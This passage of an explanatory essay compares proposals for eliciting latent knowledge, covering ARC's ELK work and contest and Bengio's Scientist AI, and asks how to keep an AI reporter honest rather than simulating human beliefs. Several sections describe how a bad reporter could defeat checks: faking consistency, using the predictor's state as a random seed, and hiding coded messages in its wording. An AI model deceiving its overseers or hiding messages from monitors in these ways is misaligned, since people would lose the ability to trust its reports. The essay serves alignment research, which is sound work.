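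In the Game of Life, a large spaceship might be the only pattern of a certain size that moves at a certain speed. If 300 bits were enough to state those facts, the translator could search for the pattern that fits them and leave out the 10,000 bits that describe its cells. The translator would then be shorter than the simulator, although the search might take a long time. Christiano and colleagues think that combining this method with the reward for compressing the predictor could plausibly make the translator and predictor together shorter than the simulator and predictor.

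"Whatever the observers would take for this spaceship" also has every property the observers know about, so the reporter has to describe a family of functions that includes the intended meaning and excludes the simulated one. Training could search for such a family, so nobody would have to write it by hand, but this leaves the hardest part of the problem to the search, and it is not clear that such a family exists.

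Some contestants wanted to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The compressed state would have to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the observations, which would make it harder for the reporter to compute what people would conclude from them. In the worst case, though, the compressor could simulate people itself. It could compute which situations people would consider possible and how likely they would find each one, then give shorter codes to the likelier ones. An answer people consider 99% likely would take about 0.01 bits, and one they consider 1% likely would take about 6.6 bits. This code would be shorter than an honest one because it would discard everything in the state that has no meaning for people, but it would also reproduce their mistakes.

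The most direct way to build that code would require listing every possible world, so building it may not be feasible. The Alignment Research Center calls its feasibility an additional pessimistic assumption. It expects the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others. That would be an improvement, but readers would not know which parts of a report to trust.

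### Scientist AI and short theories

Scientist AI's preference for compact theories concerns the text and not the program that writes it. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues give each theory a prior probability that halves with every additional bit, so that

P(T | data) ∝ 2^(−length of T) × P(data | T).

Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable under the prior, before any data are considered. Bengio and colleagues also offer this penalty as a reason to expect few theories with hidden goals. The prior does not measure the length of the network that produces the theories, so if that network learned to write what people would accept, the prior would count only the bits in its texts.

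This doesn't make the preference a mistake, because a prior is part of how the system forms its beliefs. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues define honesty relative to the prior and the data, so the system can honestly report a short, false theory if it is the most probable one given both. But the prior cannot ensure that the text matches what the predictor represents.

A preference for shorter theories can help the system separate facts from what people say about them. If 50 messages say that a bridge has closed, and each takes 10 bits to explain on its own, all 50 take 500 bits. A theory that uses 30 bits to state "the bridge is closed" and one bit for each message takes only 80. The rumor "everyone believes the bridge is closed" might shorten the explanation just as much. But if a traffic counter also shows no cars, the closure explains that too, while the rumor theory needs another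 cause for the missing cars. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues hope that favoring succinct hypotheses will disentangle causes in this way. The method relies on the data including evidence, like the traffic count, that people's beliefs alone don't explain. If a thief has faked every sensor, the theory that the camera works is likely to be shorter than the true one.

The preference can also lead to omissions. A complete theory of collisions might compete with a vaguer one that says only that a region may end up with four cells, five or none. If the vaguer theory gives each outcome a one-in-three chance and the complete theory predicts the outcome with certainty, the complete theory gains about 1.58 bits per collision. If stating the mechanism takes 80 bits, the vaguer theory scores better for the first 50 collisions. If the data contain no collisions, it always scores better, even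 if the predictor has worked out the mechanism from other evidence. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts similar omissions, saying that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Withheld knowledge can be a serious loss for someone who wants a theory.

Bengio and colleagues also argued in 2025 that compact theories will tend to be interpretable, because scientific explanations often consist of concise causal mechanisms. Length alone gives weak support for this. The rules of the Game of Life fit into 18 digits:

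```
000100000 001100000
```

The first nine show whether a dead cell with zero to eight live neighbors comes alive, and the last nine whether a live cell survives. The theory is unreadable without that key, and even with it, few readers could see that the rules permit gliders. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go. Its nine rules fit on a page of code, but playing it at human level or better takes a comparatively large neural network. They use the example to show that a world can be much simpler to describe than to answer questions about. It also shows that a reader may learn little from a theory that is short and complete.

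Other parts of the design do more for readability, such as splitting theories into small mechanisms and, as Bengio proposes in the later talk, expressing latent variables in natural language. But the choice of language affects which theories count as short, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 proposal that choosing it is an important question. Natural languages have short names for things people already talk about. "Miasma" is one word, but a theory of viruses written for people who have never heard of them needs a definition. If that definition takes 300 bits, the theory of viruses starts with odds of 2³⁰⁰ to one against it. Enough data will overcome this, but until then the prior favors familiar concepts, which are also the ones a human simulator would use.

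The search for theories could add to that advantage. No system can examine every possible theory, and Bengio and colleagues compare the task to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it doesn't overlook ideas people have already had. This is sensible, and the formula would still rank a better theory higher if the search found one. If the search found none, the system would report the best human theory, and readers might find it convincing because it was familiar.

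## Penalizing computation time and inconsistency

A short program can still take a long time to run, so developers could also penalize a reporter for the time it needs to answer. This might help because the direct translator can build on work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this proposal too, but thought it left much more hope than the earlier ones.

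### Reusing the predictor's inference

A human simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net to answer even one question. The predictor has already done inference in its own net to make the forecast, so a direct translator can look up the result. Developers would replace the complexity term in the reporter's training loss with the reporter's running time.

Looking up node values also takes time. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes. Christiano and colleagues think that at this size, almost any question could require looking at many of them. For illustration, suppose also that the translator needs two steps per node, one to fetch the value and one to combine it with the others, and that human inference takes 10¹² steps.

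| Share of nodes the translator reads | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | Translator is 50 times faster |
| 5% | 10¹² | 10¹² | Tie |
| 10% | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹² | Simulator is twice as fast |

If the predictor were ten times larger and nothing else changed, the tie would occur at 0.5%. So a large enough predictor would make this penalty ineffective, much as it does the complexity penalty.

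But the simulator's time may grow as well. In the earlier example, the operator exploits one of a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software and then labels the scene. If checking a vulnerability takes 10¹⁰ steps, the simulator needs 10¹² steps to check all of them. With better tools, the operator might have 100,000 to choose from, and the simulator would need 10¹⁵ steps. The predictor can't forecast the video without working out what the exploit does, so the translator can look that up. Even if the translator reads 10% of the nodes, it is now 500 times faster than the simulator.

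The counterexample is a training set in which human inference is easy. If people could explain a typical training scene in 10⁹ steps, a translator that reads 0.1% of the nodes would be 20 times slower than the simulator. To avoid this, developers need problems that are hard for human inference, that the predictor has solved anyway, and whose answers somebody knows. Nobody can feasibly recover an encrypted message from the ciphertext alone, but if the predictor can't either, neither reporter can answer the question, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset of such problems exists.

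Translation would also have to be the best way to save computation time. A simulator might instead read from the predictor which vulnerability the operator exploited, then test only that one. It could still fail on tampering that people don't understand, but it would contain a small piece of a translator. Christiano and colleagues would count this as progress, because they consider finding any task for which translation is the answer to be the hardest part of the problem. They suggest using imitative generalization to give people the information that helps them do well at the same task. People could then use the part that translates and leave out the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would push a typical bad reporter to use translation in this way.

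Developers could also make the observations harder to simulate. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a forerunner of the 2021 report, Christiano considers AI helpers that design increasingly clever sensors. A simulator would have to work out what all those sensors show, but Christiano suspects it could skip most of the detail by estimating how a contest between the sensors and an attacker would end. The translator would then gain only a modest, fixed advantage, unless the sensors became impossible to fool.

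If the time penalty is too strong, it favors neither reporter, because the fastest way to answer training questions is to store the answers in a table, which is useless for new scenes. Developers could prevent this by penalizing complexity too, but that would also penalize the translator for its dictionary.

### What a theory costs to write and to use

The translator's advantage is largest when people ask one question at a time, because the simulator has to run its whole inference for a single answer. A theory covers many concepts, and the simulator can get all of them from one inference. If the translator needs 2 × 10¹⁰ steps per concept and the simulator's inference takes 10¹², the translator is 50 times faster on one question. But to collect the material for a theory with 100 concepts, the translator needs 2 × 10¹² steps, twice as many as the simulator.

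The simulator then has to find a text that people will accept. If it tests 1,000 drafts on a model of its readers, at 10¹² steps each, it needs 10¹⁵ steps. If people accept the same theory every time, it can copy a stored text instead.

People write a theory once and may use it many times. Let W be the cost of writing it, w the cost of each use and m the number of uses, so that the total cost is

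W + m·w.

In the Game of Life, suppose it takes 10 steps to look up a collision in the observers' table of object types. A reader who applies the rules for cells must update perhaps 1,000 cells 100 times, which takes 10⁵ steps. A longer version of the cell theory also lists what happens when a glider hits a block or a tub on each of the six lanes, so its readers can also look up the result in 10 steps.

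| Theory | Writing (W) | Each use (w) | Total for 10⁹ uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object types, copied from memory | 10⁴ | 10 | 10¹⁰ |
| Object types, chosen from 1,000 drafts | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| Rules for cells | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁵ | 1.02 × 10¹⁴ |
| Rules for cells with a list of collisions | 2 × 10¹² | 10 | 2.01 × 10¹² |

Penalizing only the steps needed to use a theory would be a mistake. It would rank the vague table of types above the bare rules, and it could not separate the table from the best theory, since both take 10 steps to use. Such a penalty makes sense only between theories that predict equally well. The list of collisions takes 1.2 million extra steps to write and saves almost 100,000 steps per use, so by the thirteenth use it has saved more steps than it took to write. Even between theories that predict equally well, the penalty doesn't stop a theory from leaving out the mechanism.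 Once readers have the list, they could predict those 12 collisions just as well without the rules for cells, but they could no longer work out a new one.

Penalizing total computation time has a different weakness. Over 10¹² uses, writing the best theory adds an average of only two steps per use, so the total is weak evidence of how the reporter produced the text.

Penalizing the computation time spent writing a theory is closest to the original idea, because the translator saves time at that stage by reusing the predictor's inference. This penalty favors the translator over a simulator that tests 1,000 drafts, but a simulator that copies a stored text is faster than both. Developers could make copying useless by training on many simulated worlds with different laws. It probably makes sense to penalize writing time in those worlds and to judge each theory by its predictions when it is used.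 But a simulator that could write an acceptable theory on its first attempt might still be faster than the translator.

### Penalizing what the predictor computes last

A predictor that simulates the vault minute by minute computes a theft before it computes what the camera will show afterwards. The human simulator depends on the forecast video, which is computed last. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting a reporter select which of the predictor's values to read, then penalizing it for all the computation behind those values. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo everything else without penalty.

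Suppose each simulated minute takes 10¹¹ steps. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute 10. In minute 50 the screen rips, and people watching the video notice. The translator can report the theft after simulating 10 minutes, which takes 10¹² steps. The simulator has to simulate all 50 minutes, or 5 × 10¹² steps, to determine whether people will find out.

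Penalizing computation time may not produce an honest reporter, because a reporter can save time by looking for an early argument that settles the answer. An honest reporter would say "yes, the diamond is there" only after finding an argument that the diamond will be there. A faster reporter would also say it after finding an argument that people will believe it is there. People's beliefs are correct in the training scenes, so this shortcut never produces a wrong answer there, and training may reward it.

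Suppose another robber tampers with the camera in minute 5 so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At that point the predictor has not yet established whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people won't believe it happened. The faster reporter stops there and says the diamond is safe.

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed instead to penalize a reporter for the number of values it reads. The same counterexample applies, because finding out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer values than finding out what is true. Others proposed showing each of many reporters a random part of the predictor's state, hoping that some parts would allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer values, nearly every part that allows translation may also allow simulation.

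For theories, the penalty on late values can put the translator at a disadvantage. The simulator in the vault has to wait for the observations because the predictor must forecast them, but people often want a theory of data they already have. The observers in the Game of Life have their totals from the start, whereas the predictor identifies a tub only after discarding nearly all the other histories. A reporter can also compute early what people will accept. The observers' table treats every collision as random, so they would accept it almost regardless of what the predictor later inferred. The penalty would be more useful if developers asked for theories of events nobody had observed yet.

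### Comparing reports across inputs

A human simulator treats each scene separately and tells the story people would find most convincing. Its stories about different scenes may not fit together, so developers could run the reporter on many scenes and let people look for patterns. For example, two scenes might involve nearly identical actions and footage, with tampering obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be reporting what people can notice.

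Christiano and colleagues work through a subtler check. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The diamond can look safe afterwards either because the vault succeeded or because someone tampered with the camera. Let X be a property of the vault's actions that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory. Given X, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance of a successful defense at 1%. People can see X but don't know what it does, and they give each event a 1% chance.

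According to the predictor, the diamond will look safe in about 50% of scenes with X. When people see a diamond that looks safe, they consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of all scenes with X.

| Reported in scenes with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defense | 1% | 25% |
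| Both | About 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The simulator almost never reports both events, because a person who has one explanation for why the diamond looks safe doesn't need the other. Developers could penalize this pattern. The real events may not be independent either, since the vault might have the resources for only one of them. But if people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, the simulator will always make the events look more negatively correlated than the translator does. If people overestimate it, the simulator's error goes the other way. Developers can find out which case applies by asking the reporter about many random scenes.

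Checks like these could make simulation slow. To keep its stories consistent, a simulator has to work out its answers for other scenes too, and if developers choose those scenes at random, it can't predict which ones they will check. Working through 100 scenes at 10¹² steps each would take 10¹⁴ steps. Even a translator that reads 10% of the predictor's nodes would be 50 times faster.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say. Two provers who can't communicate have to tell a consistent story without either knowing what the verifier asked the other, and in general they can't work out how to do that even in exponential time. So honesty is the best strategy for a much wider class of problems with two provers than with one.

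### Learning to look consistent

A bad reporter could still learn to pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. People often have to use other standards, such as simplicity, to choose between several consistent stories.

In the vault example, the cheating reporter starts from the human simulator's answers. It finds a property like X and a pair of claims that would appear too strongly correlated, positively or negatively, in those answers. It then changes some answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the footage. It repeats this for other properties until the reduction in the consistency penalty outweighs the loss from departing from human answers. The result could look even more consistent than the direct translator, because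 honest answers will sometimes conflict with people's mistaken expectations.

Most of this work depends only on the human model, so the computation it takes does not grow with the size of the predictor. Finding out where people's expectations are wrong is the exception, because it seems to require running the predictor on many scenes. But running a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal the same errors. Suppose the human net has a million nodes, this intermediate model has two million and the predictor has 10¹⁸, and each run takes one step per node. A million runs of the intermediate model then take 2 × 10¹² steps. A translator that reads 0.1% of the predictor's nodes, at two steps each, takes 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is 1,000 times as many.

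Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the translator a large speed advantage, but they don't have a general method for constructing such checks.

### Theories that overlap

Several theories of related phenomena give readers more to compare than single answers do. For example, the Game of Life observers have a microscope that shows cells in only some regions. If the reporter is a human simulator and writes a separate theory for each region, it gives the rules for cells where people can see cells and the table of types elsewhere. Readers might accept either theory alone, but together they imply that the laws of the world change at the edge of the microscope's view.

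Readers could test this by applying both theories to a glider that crosses the edge. They could also take the definition of "block" from one theory, substitute it into the other, and see whether the second theory still makes the same predictions. Some theories should combine to give a third. If one describes what a glider does to a block and another describes what the next glider does, together they should match a theory of two gliders in a row. (Scientist AI is meant to have a related property, that the probabilities it gives to different statements fit together.)

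An honest reporter's theories can also disagree. A theory that treats water as a continuous liquid gives the wrong result for a drop of 10 molecules, but an engineer can still use it for pipes. Each theory should therefore state where it applies, and readers should compare two theories only where both apply. If developers penalized every disagreement, the reporter could avoid the penalty by being vague, since two theories that attribute everything to chance rarely contradict each other.

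Some inconsistencies show up only across many objects. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the type A objects examined under the microscope is a tub, but the reporter's theories describe 200 type A objects elsewhere and call every one a block. If tubs are equally common there, the chance that none of the 200 is a tub is less than 1 in 25,000, so readers should be suspicious. But a simulator could correct the proportion by calling 1 in 20 objects a tub at random, without finding out which ones are tubs.

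### Random answers and hidden messages

The same trick defeated a family of contest entries. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, the center's researchers could describe a failure case for every strategy they had thought of. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mainly for proposals that got past every counterexample they had listed, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000.

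Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, since an ordinary human simulator gives the same answer for all predictor states that imply the same footage. Developers could reward answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's state changes.

A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. Suppose people who saw the footage would put the chance of a theft at 1%. The simulator can then answer "stolen" in a random-looking 1% of the states that imply this footage. Its answers vary as much as people's uncertainty allows, but they are unrelated to where the diamond is. This adds very little to the simulator's length or computation time. A theory reporter could likewise choose its mechanisms at random from the theories that people find plausible.

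Random-looking answers are hard to use, so many contestants proposed instead to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal values. The reporter could then hide a message to that system in its wording. Twenty sentences with two equivalent phrasings each can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million states. A written theory has much more room for such a message than a yes-or-no answer.

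Contestants suggested removing differences in phrasing and adding consistency checks, which would stop the reporter from inventing answers wherever people are unsure. A reporter might still encode its message in its choice of which possible world to describe, for example through details unrelated to the vault, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid asking about those, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open. According to the Alignment Research Center, even the answer to whether tampering occurred could become part of the code. Such proposals won prizes because encoding information this way may not always be feasible.

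Rewarding answers that help people predict the footage doesn't work either. The simulator has the forecast when it chooses its answers, and it describes a world that works as people expect. That description can help them predict the footage more than the truth would.

### Small changes and deliberate interventions

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the largest award in the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who proposed penalizing a reporter if its answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to put a fake screen in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. Only the tenth is fast enough to fall between two frames. The translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, but the human simulator switches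 from "stolen" to "safe".

Christiano had considered a similar condition in the earlier post on mismatched world models, but could not make it work. Developers would have to use the predictor's state to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes. Small changes in the world can also have large effects. In the Game of Life, moving a glider to another lane can determine whether a collision leaves a boat or nothing, so the predictions of an honest theory of collisions must also change abruptly.

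Another prize-winning idea was to intervene on the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to its state that leads the reporter to answer one question differently, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. If the reporter now answers that the robber never entered, it should no longer describe a theft. A bad reporter could pass this test by checking one particular signal in the predictor's state. If the intervention alters that signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for the hypothetical case and simulates a person reasoning about that case. The procedure would select this change because it is much smaller than a realistic change to the predictor's picture of the world.

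Several contestants wanted to start with a simple predictor, for which translation might be the easiest way to answer, and then update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. This could work until the predictor gained a fundamentally new way of forecasting. A predictor that had tracked gliders as whole objects might begin to simulate cells, giving the new method a small weight. The translator would immediately need a complete dictionary for cells, and it might be simpler to add a human simulator for that part. The reporter could then translate some facts and simulate a human's answers about others, depending on how the predictor stored them.

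One proposal used computation time more directly by having the predictor pass a description of the scene, in human terms, to a second AI system that reasons as people do, then use that system's conclusions in its own forecast. A translated description would save the predictor work, but a simulated one would not, because the predictor would already have done the second system's reasoning to produce it. However, the predictor could save even more work by describing an imaginary room with a computer in the corner that runs whatever program the predictor needs. If the computer's output seemed important enough, the second system would spend its time running the program, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

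### The approaches ARC favored

ARC did not rank the contest entries, and it warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. It also found that most submissions explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

Among the penalties in their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were particularly optimistic about combining those on computation time and late-computed values with consistency checks. If they had to deploy a powerful system without a full solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter described tampering. They would not wait for the reporters to agree, because human simulators can easily agree with one another. Applied to scientific theories, this policy would mean investigating a theory that describes a hidden mechanism even if all the other theories omit that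 mechanism.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent, although they admitted that the idea was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. The predictor might have one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between them. A translator would be consistent because it exposes that connection, whereas a simulator is consistent largely because it searches for stories that fit people's expectations. Developers could train the reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, then favor explanations that are simple or that rest on the predictor's structure. They would first need a precise definition of a "reason", which Christiano and colleagues did not have.

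ARC's current research is close to this idea. Christiano returned to lead the organization in 2026. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain mechanistically why a trained network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better training loss. The plan assumes that such explanations exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely and gives the second less than even odds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

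## Making predictions depend on the written theory

Under most of the penalties discussed so far, the predictor makes its forecast and the reporter then writes a report that has no effect on it. If the forecast had to come from the report, leaving something important out of the report would make the forecast worse. Prediction error would then penalize a bad report even when nobody knew what a good one should contain.

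### Forecasting from the answers alone

One prize-winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest splits the system into a reporter and a predictor. Only the reporter sees the observations, such as the first half of a video. The predictor must forecast the second half by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. Developers train the whole system to reduce forecast error. They use reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to good results, to teach the predictor what to ask. They also train the reporter on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to human usage.

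An example from the Game of Life shows why simulating the observers would make predictions less accurate. Suppose that 1 in 20 type A objects is a tub, that the reporter can work out which ones from the totals, and that a glider is about to hit each object on the first lane. If the reporter answers "block" or "tub" honestly, the predictor can forecast the final total, 4 or 5, with certainty. If the reporter simulates the observers, it always answers "block", and the predictor's best forecast is to give 4 a probability of 95%. Its loss is then 0.07 bits when the object is a block and 4.3 bits when it is a tub, or about 0.29 bits per collision on average. After 1,000 collisions, the predictor's total loss is about 286 bits higher than with honest answers, even though nobody has labeled any tubs.

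This works only if the training data include cases that people don't understand and in which the hidden fact affects what happens next. In the SmartVault, a fake screen that eventually rips meets this condition, but a camera feed that a thief fakes forever does not.

### Private codes and shifting words

This reporter, like others rewarded for helping an AI system, could hide the missing 0.29 bits in its wording. For example, it could write "It is a block" for a block and "This is a block" for a tub. The Alignment Research Center's reviewers thought simple channels like this are essentially always available.

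The contestants suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers and training another network to detect questions and answers that don't look human. These measures would discourage arbitrary changes of wording but not codes that use subtler choices, such as which possible world to describe. According to the Alignment Research Center, such proposals are most plausible when the system reading the answers has limited computing power, because it may then be unable to decode a complicated message.

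The predictor could also avoid the reporter's conclusions by asking only for its observations. In the Game of Life, it could ask for every total and make the inferences itself. The answers would all be true, but the forecast would no longer depend on the reporter's claims about blocks and tubs. A limit on length helps because a thousand totals of up to a million cells take about 20,000 bits, while the word "tub" takes a few.

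The same limit can remove details that the forecast needs. A region of a million cells with no regularity takes a million bits to describe, far more than a few pages of text can hold. The system would forecast worse than a rival without the restriction. The contestants thought the loss might be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, is enough for good predictions. That seems reasonable for a vault, but less so for something like protein folding, where there may be no short summary.

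Unfamiliar concepts cause a different problem, because the argument for honesty depends on the reporter being able to translate its picture of the world into human terms without losing much. Suppose it tracks viruses, but the people who trained its language know only "miasma". Its reports would give better forecasts of who falls ill next if it used that word wherever the virus is present, rather than as those people use it, so training would reward the change. Training the reporter to write useful reports can therefore lead it to depart from the accepted meanings of words exactly where people lack the right concept.

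### How Scientist AI uses written hypotheses

The Scientist AI design includes a looser version of this idea, an "information bottleneck" in which predictions have to pass through a causal model written in words. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe it in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, and Bengio and colleagues give the details in their 2026 paper.

The process starts by sorting the training data into factual statements and communication acts, a step called contextualization. A record counts as factual only if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Almost everything else, even "Hello!", becomes a communication act with its source, place and date attached. Claims in scientific papers are communication acts too, so the system can consider an accepted theory without treating it as true.

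Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Some of the examples also fit the rule only loosely. Their paper treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Both are true, but people inferred them from many observations rather than simply measuring or proving them. Someone has to decide when the evidence for such a statement is strong enough, so a category that should contain only facts comes to depend partly on what people accept.

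After training on these records, the predictor can answer a query, which consists of a statement y and some context x. It may return a probability for y at once. Otherwise the explainer proposes a small set of hypotheses that bear on the question, perhaps arranged in a chain or a graph. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a sketch of a proof. The predictor gives each hypothesis a probability, and the system uses those probabilities to decide at random which hypotheses to treat as true. It repeats this K times and averages the results:

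answer = (1/K) Σ Q(y | x, zₖ).

Here zₖ is the set of hypotheses in round k, each marked true or false, and Q is the predictor's probability for y given the context and those hypotheses. The explainer does not determine what is true. Fornasiere and colleagues would even tolerate misleading arguments from it, as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

Unlike the predictor in the contest entry, this one still sees the context x, so it has less need for a private code but also for the hypotheses themselves. If Q(y | x, z) hardly changes when z changes, the system is attaching an explanation to a forecast it would have made anyway. Bengio and colleagues argue that training prevents this, because the hypotheses affect the predictor's updates and so must contribute to accuracy. Developers could check by switching a hypothesis from true to false and seeing whether the forecast changes as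 it should.

### Two sources and one claim

Whenever a record says that someone asserted X, the explainer must include "X is true" among its hypotheses. It can also propose other reasons for the assertion, such as the speaker's motives or culture. Without this rule, in subjects such as history and psychology, where nearly all the records are communication acts, the predictor could learn who says what and get no practice at judging whether any of it is true. A question in factual syntax would then be unlike anything it had learned to answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the rule forces the network to assign the claim a probability without committing to the claim itself.

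Suppose a laboratory and a newspaper both report that a lake is polluted. Before the reports, the probability of pollution was 20%. The laboratory reports pollution 80% of the time if it is there and 10% of the time if it is not. For the newspaper, the figures are 60% and 30%. If the two work independently, the calculation is:

polluted: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096

not polluted: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024

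The probability of pollution is therefore 0.096/0.120, or 80%. The laboratory's report alone would have raised it to 67%.

Now the explainer proposes that the newspaper simply copied the laboratory, which had a probability of 50% beforehand. Copying makes it twice as likely that both report pollution, so the predictor raises its probability to 67%. If the newspaper did copy, its report adds nothing, and the probability of pollution is 67%. If not, it is still 80%. Averaging gives

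2/3 × 67% + 1/3 × 80% = 71%.

The predictor then uses these hypotheses to forecast other things. If a water test is right 95% of the time, the predictor should assign a 69% probability to the test finding pollution. That probability rises to 77% if someone shows that the newspaper did its own research. A reader can see why the forecast changed and dispute a particular step, such as the chance of copying.

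### What "true" might come to mean

The example still works if we replace "the lake is polluted" everywhere with "informed people accept that the lake is polluted". If both sources write what informed people accept, all the figures can stay the same, and the predictor still answers 80%. We cannot tell from the two reports which meaning it has learned. If it has learned the second meaning, it answers questions in factual syntax as a human simulator would.

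Bengio and colleagues reply first that one fact can explain many reports, as the closed bridge did. They add that facts constrain one another, whereas people can really have made statements that contradict each other. But informed opinion can also explain many reports, so this reply works only if the data include something opinion doesn't explain, such as a water test that contradicts the experts.

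Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden meaning would increase description length. The words "the lake is polluted" appear in the laboratory's statement, in the factual hypothesis and in translations, denials and measurements. Using one meaning throughout is the shortest way to represent all of these, and a system that secretly used another would need better predictions to make up for the extra bits. They call this semantic anchoring.

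A variable that records whether informed people accept a claim could sometimes predict the data better than one that records whether the claim is true. Suppose the system keeps only one variable for each claim. Half of all claims are true, and informed people judge both true and false claims correctly 95% of the time. Tests are also right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent of people's errors. A source asserts 80% of the claims that informed people accept and 10% of those they reject. Compared with knowing what people accept, knowing the truth then reduces the information needed to predict each test by about 0.17 bits but increases the information needed to predict each report by about 0.08 bits. Acceptance is therefore the more useful variable once there are more than about two reports per test, and most of the training data are reports.

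A system that keeps separate variables for truth and acceptance can predict tests from the first and reports from the second. It gains nothing by calling acceptance "truth", especially since "informed people accept X" already describes acceptance. The argument from description length is fairly convincing for such a system. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would build both variables and attach the right words to them.

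The remaining reply is that the predictor's stated probabilities must be consistent with one another. In the lake example, if the predictor gives pollution an 80% probability and knows how accurate the water test is, it can't also give a positive test a 30% probability, because the other figures imply 77%. Bengio and colleagues expect the training objective to penalize such conflicts, so an explanation that sounds good but does not support its conclusion would raise the loss.

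Requiring coherence rules out a crude confusion of truth with acceptance. The lake is either polluted or not, so the probabilities of those two claims must add up to 100%. Informed people may accept neither claim, so the probabilities that they accept each one can add up to much less. But the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about reasons with a Bayes net, and the probabilities in a Bayes net always cohere. It would report what a perfectly consistent person would believe, so a coherence check alone would not expose it. Its answers would do worse only where they led to bad forecasts.

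Bengio and colleagues reserve the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their definitions and requirements. They assume, but do not prove, that factual variables will dominate the best explanations and that the predictor will interpret statements as people intend. They do prove that if the trained predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives, it will become vanishingly rare for the predictor to assign a statement high probability when the posterior does not. For example, it would almost never give a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gave it less than 90%. The convergence is also an assumption, and the posterior can still be wrong about the world.

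They want developers to test the assumptions about meaning in any system they build. Developers could read samples of the explainer's hypotheses. They could also ask about the same claim in factual syntax and as a communication act, to see whether the answers differ where they should. Other checks are whether answers stay the same when a claim is paraphrased or translated, and whether they are consistent across claims that contradict or entail each other. The hardest proposed test uses factual syntax in subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts.

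A predictor that simulates a consistent, well-informed person might pass most of these tests. A more revealing test would use claims that informed people once accepted and measurements later refuted. Developers could train the predictor on records from before the refutation, including data that was already evidence against the claims, then check whether its answer in factual syntax differs from expert opinion at the time. This test would still cover only mistakes that people have since discovered.

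During the 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, someone asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest. Bengio said that the meanings of latent variables might drift, a possibility that the arguments against it could not completely rule out, and suggested tests that compare these meanings with those of a normal language model. Such tests would catch a predictor that used "polluted" to mean something bizarre. They are poor at detecting a predictor that confuses what is true with what people accept as true, because the comparison model learned its language from what people write.

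The way the initial facts are chosen could make that confusion worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that a rough first version might use only facts that 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio replied that building such an early version was the plan. This would keep out most errors, but every fact in the training data would then be something people accept, so "true" and "accepted" would fit the factual records equally well.

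### Does a unique optimum escape the impossibility theorem?

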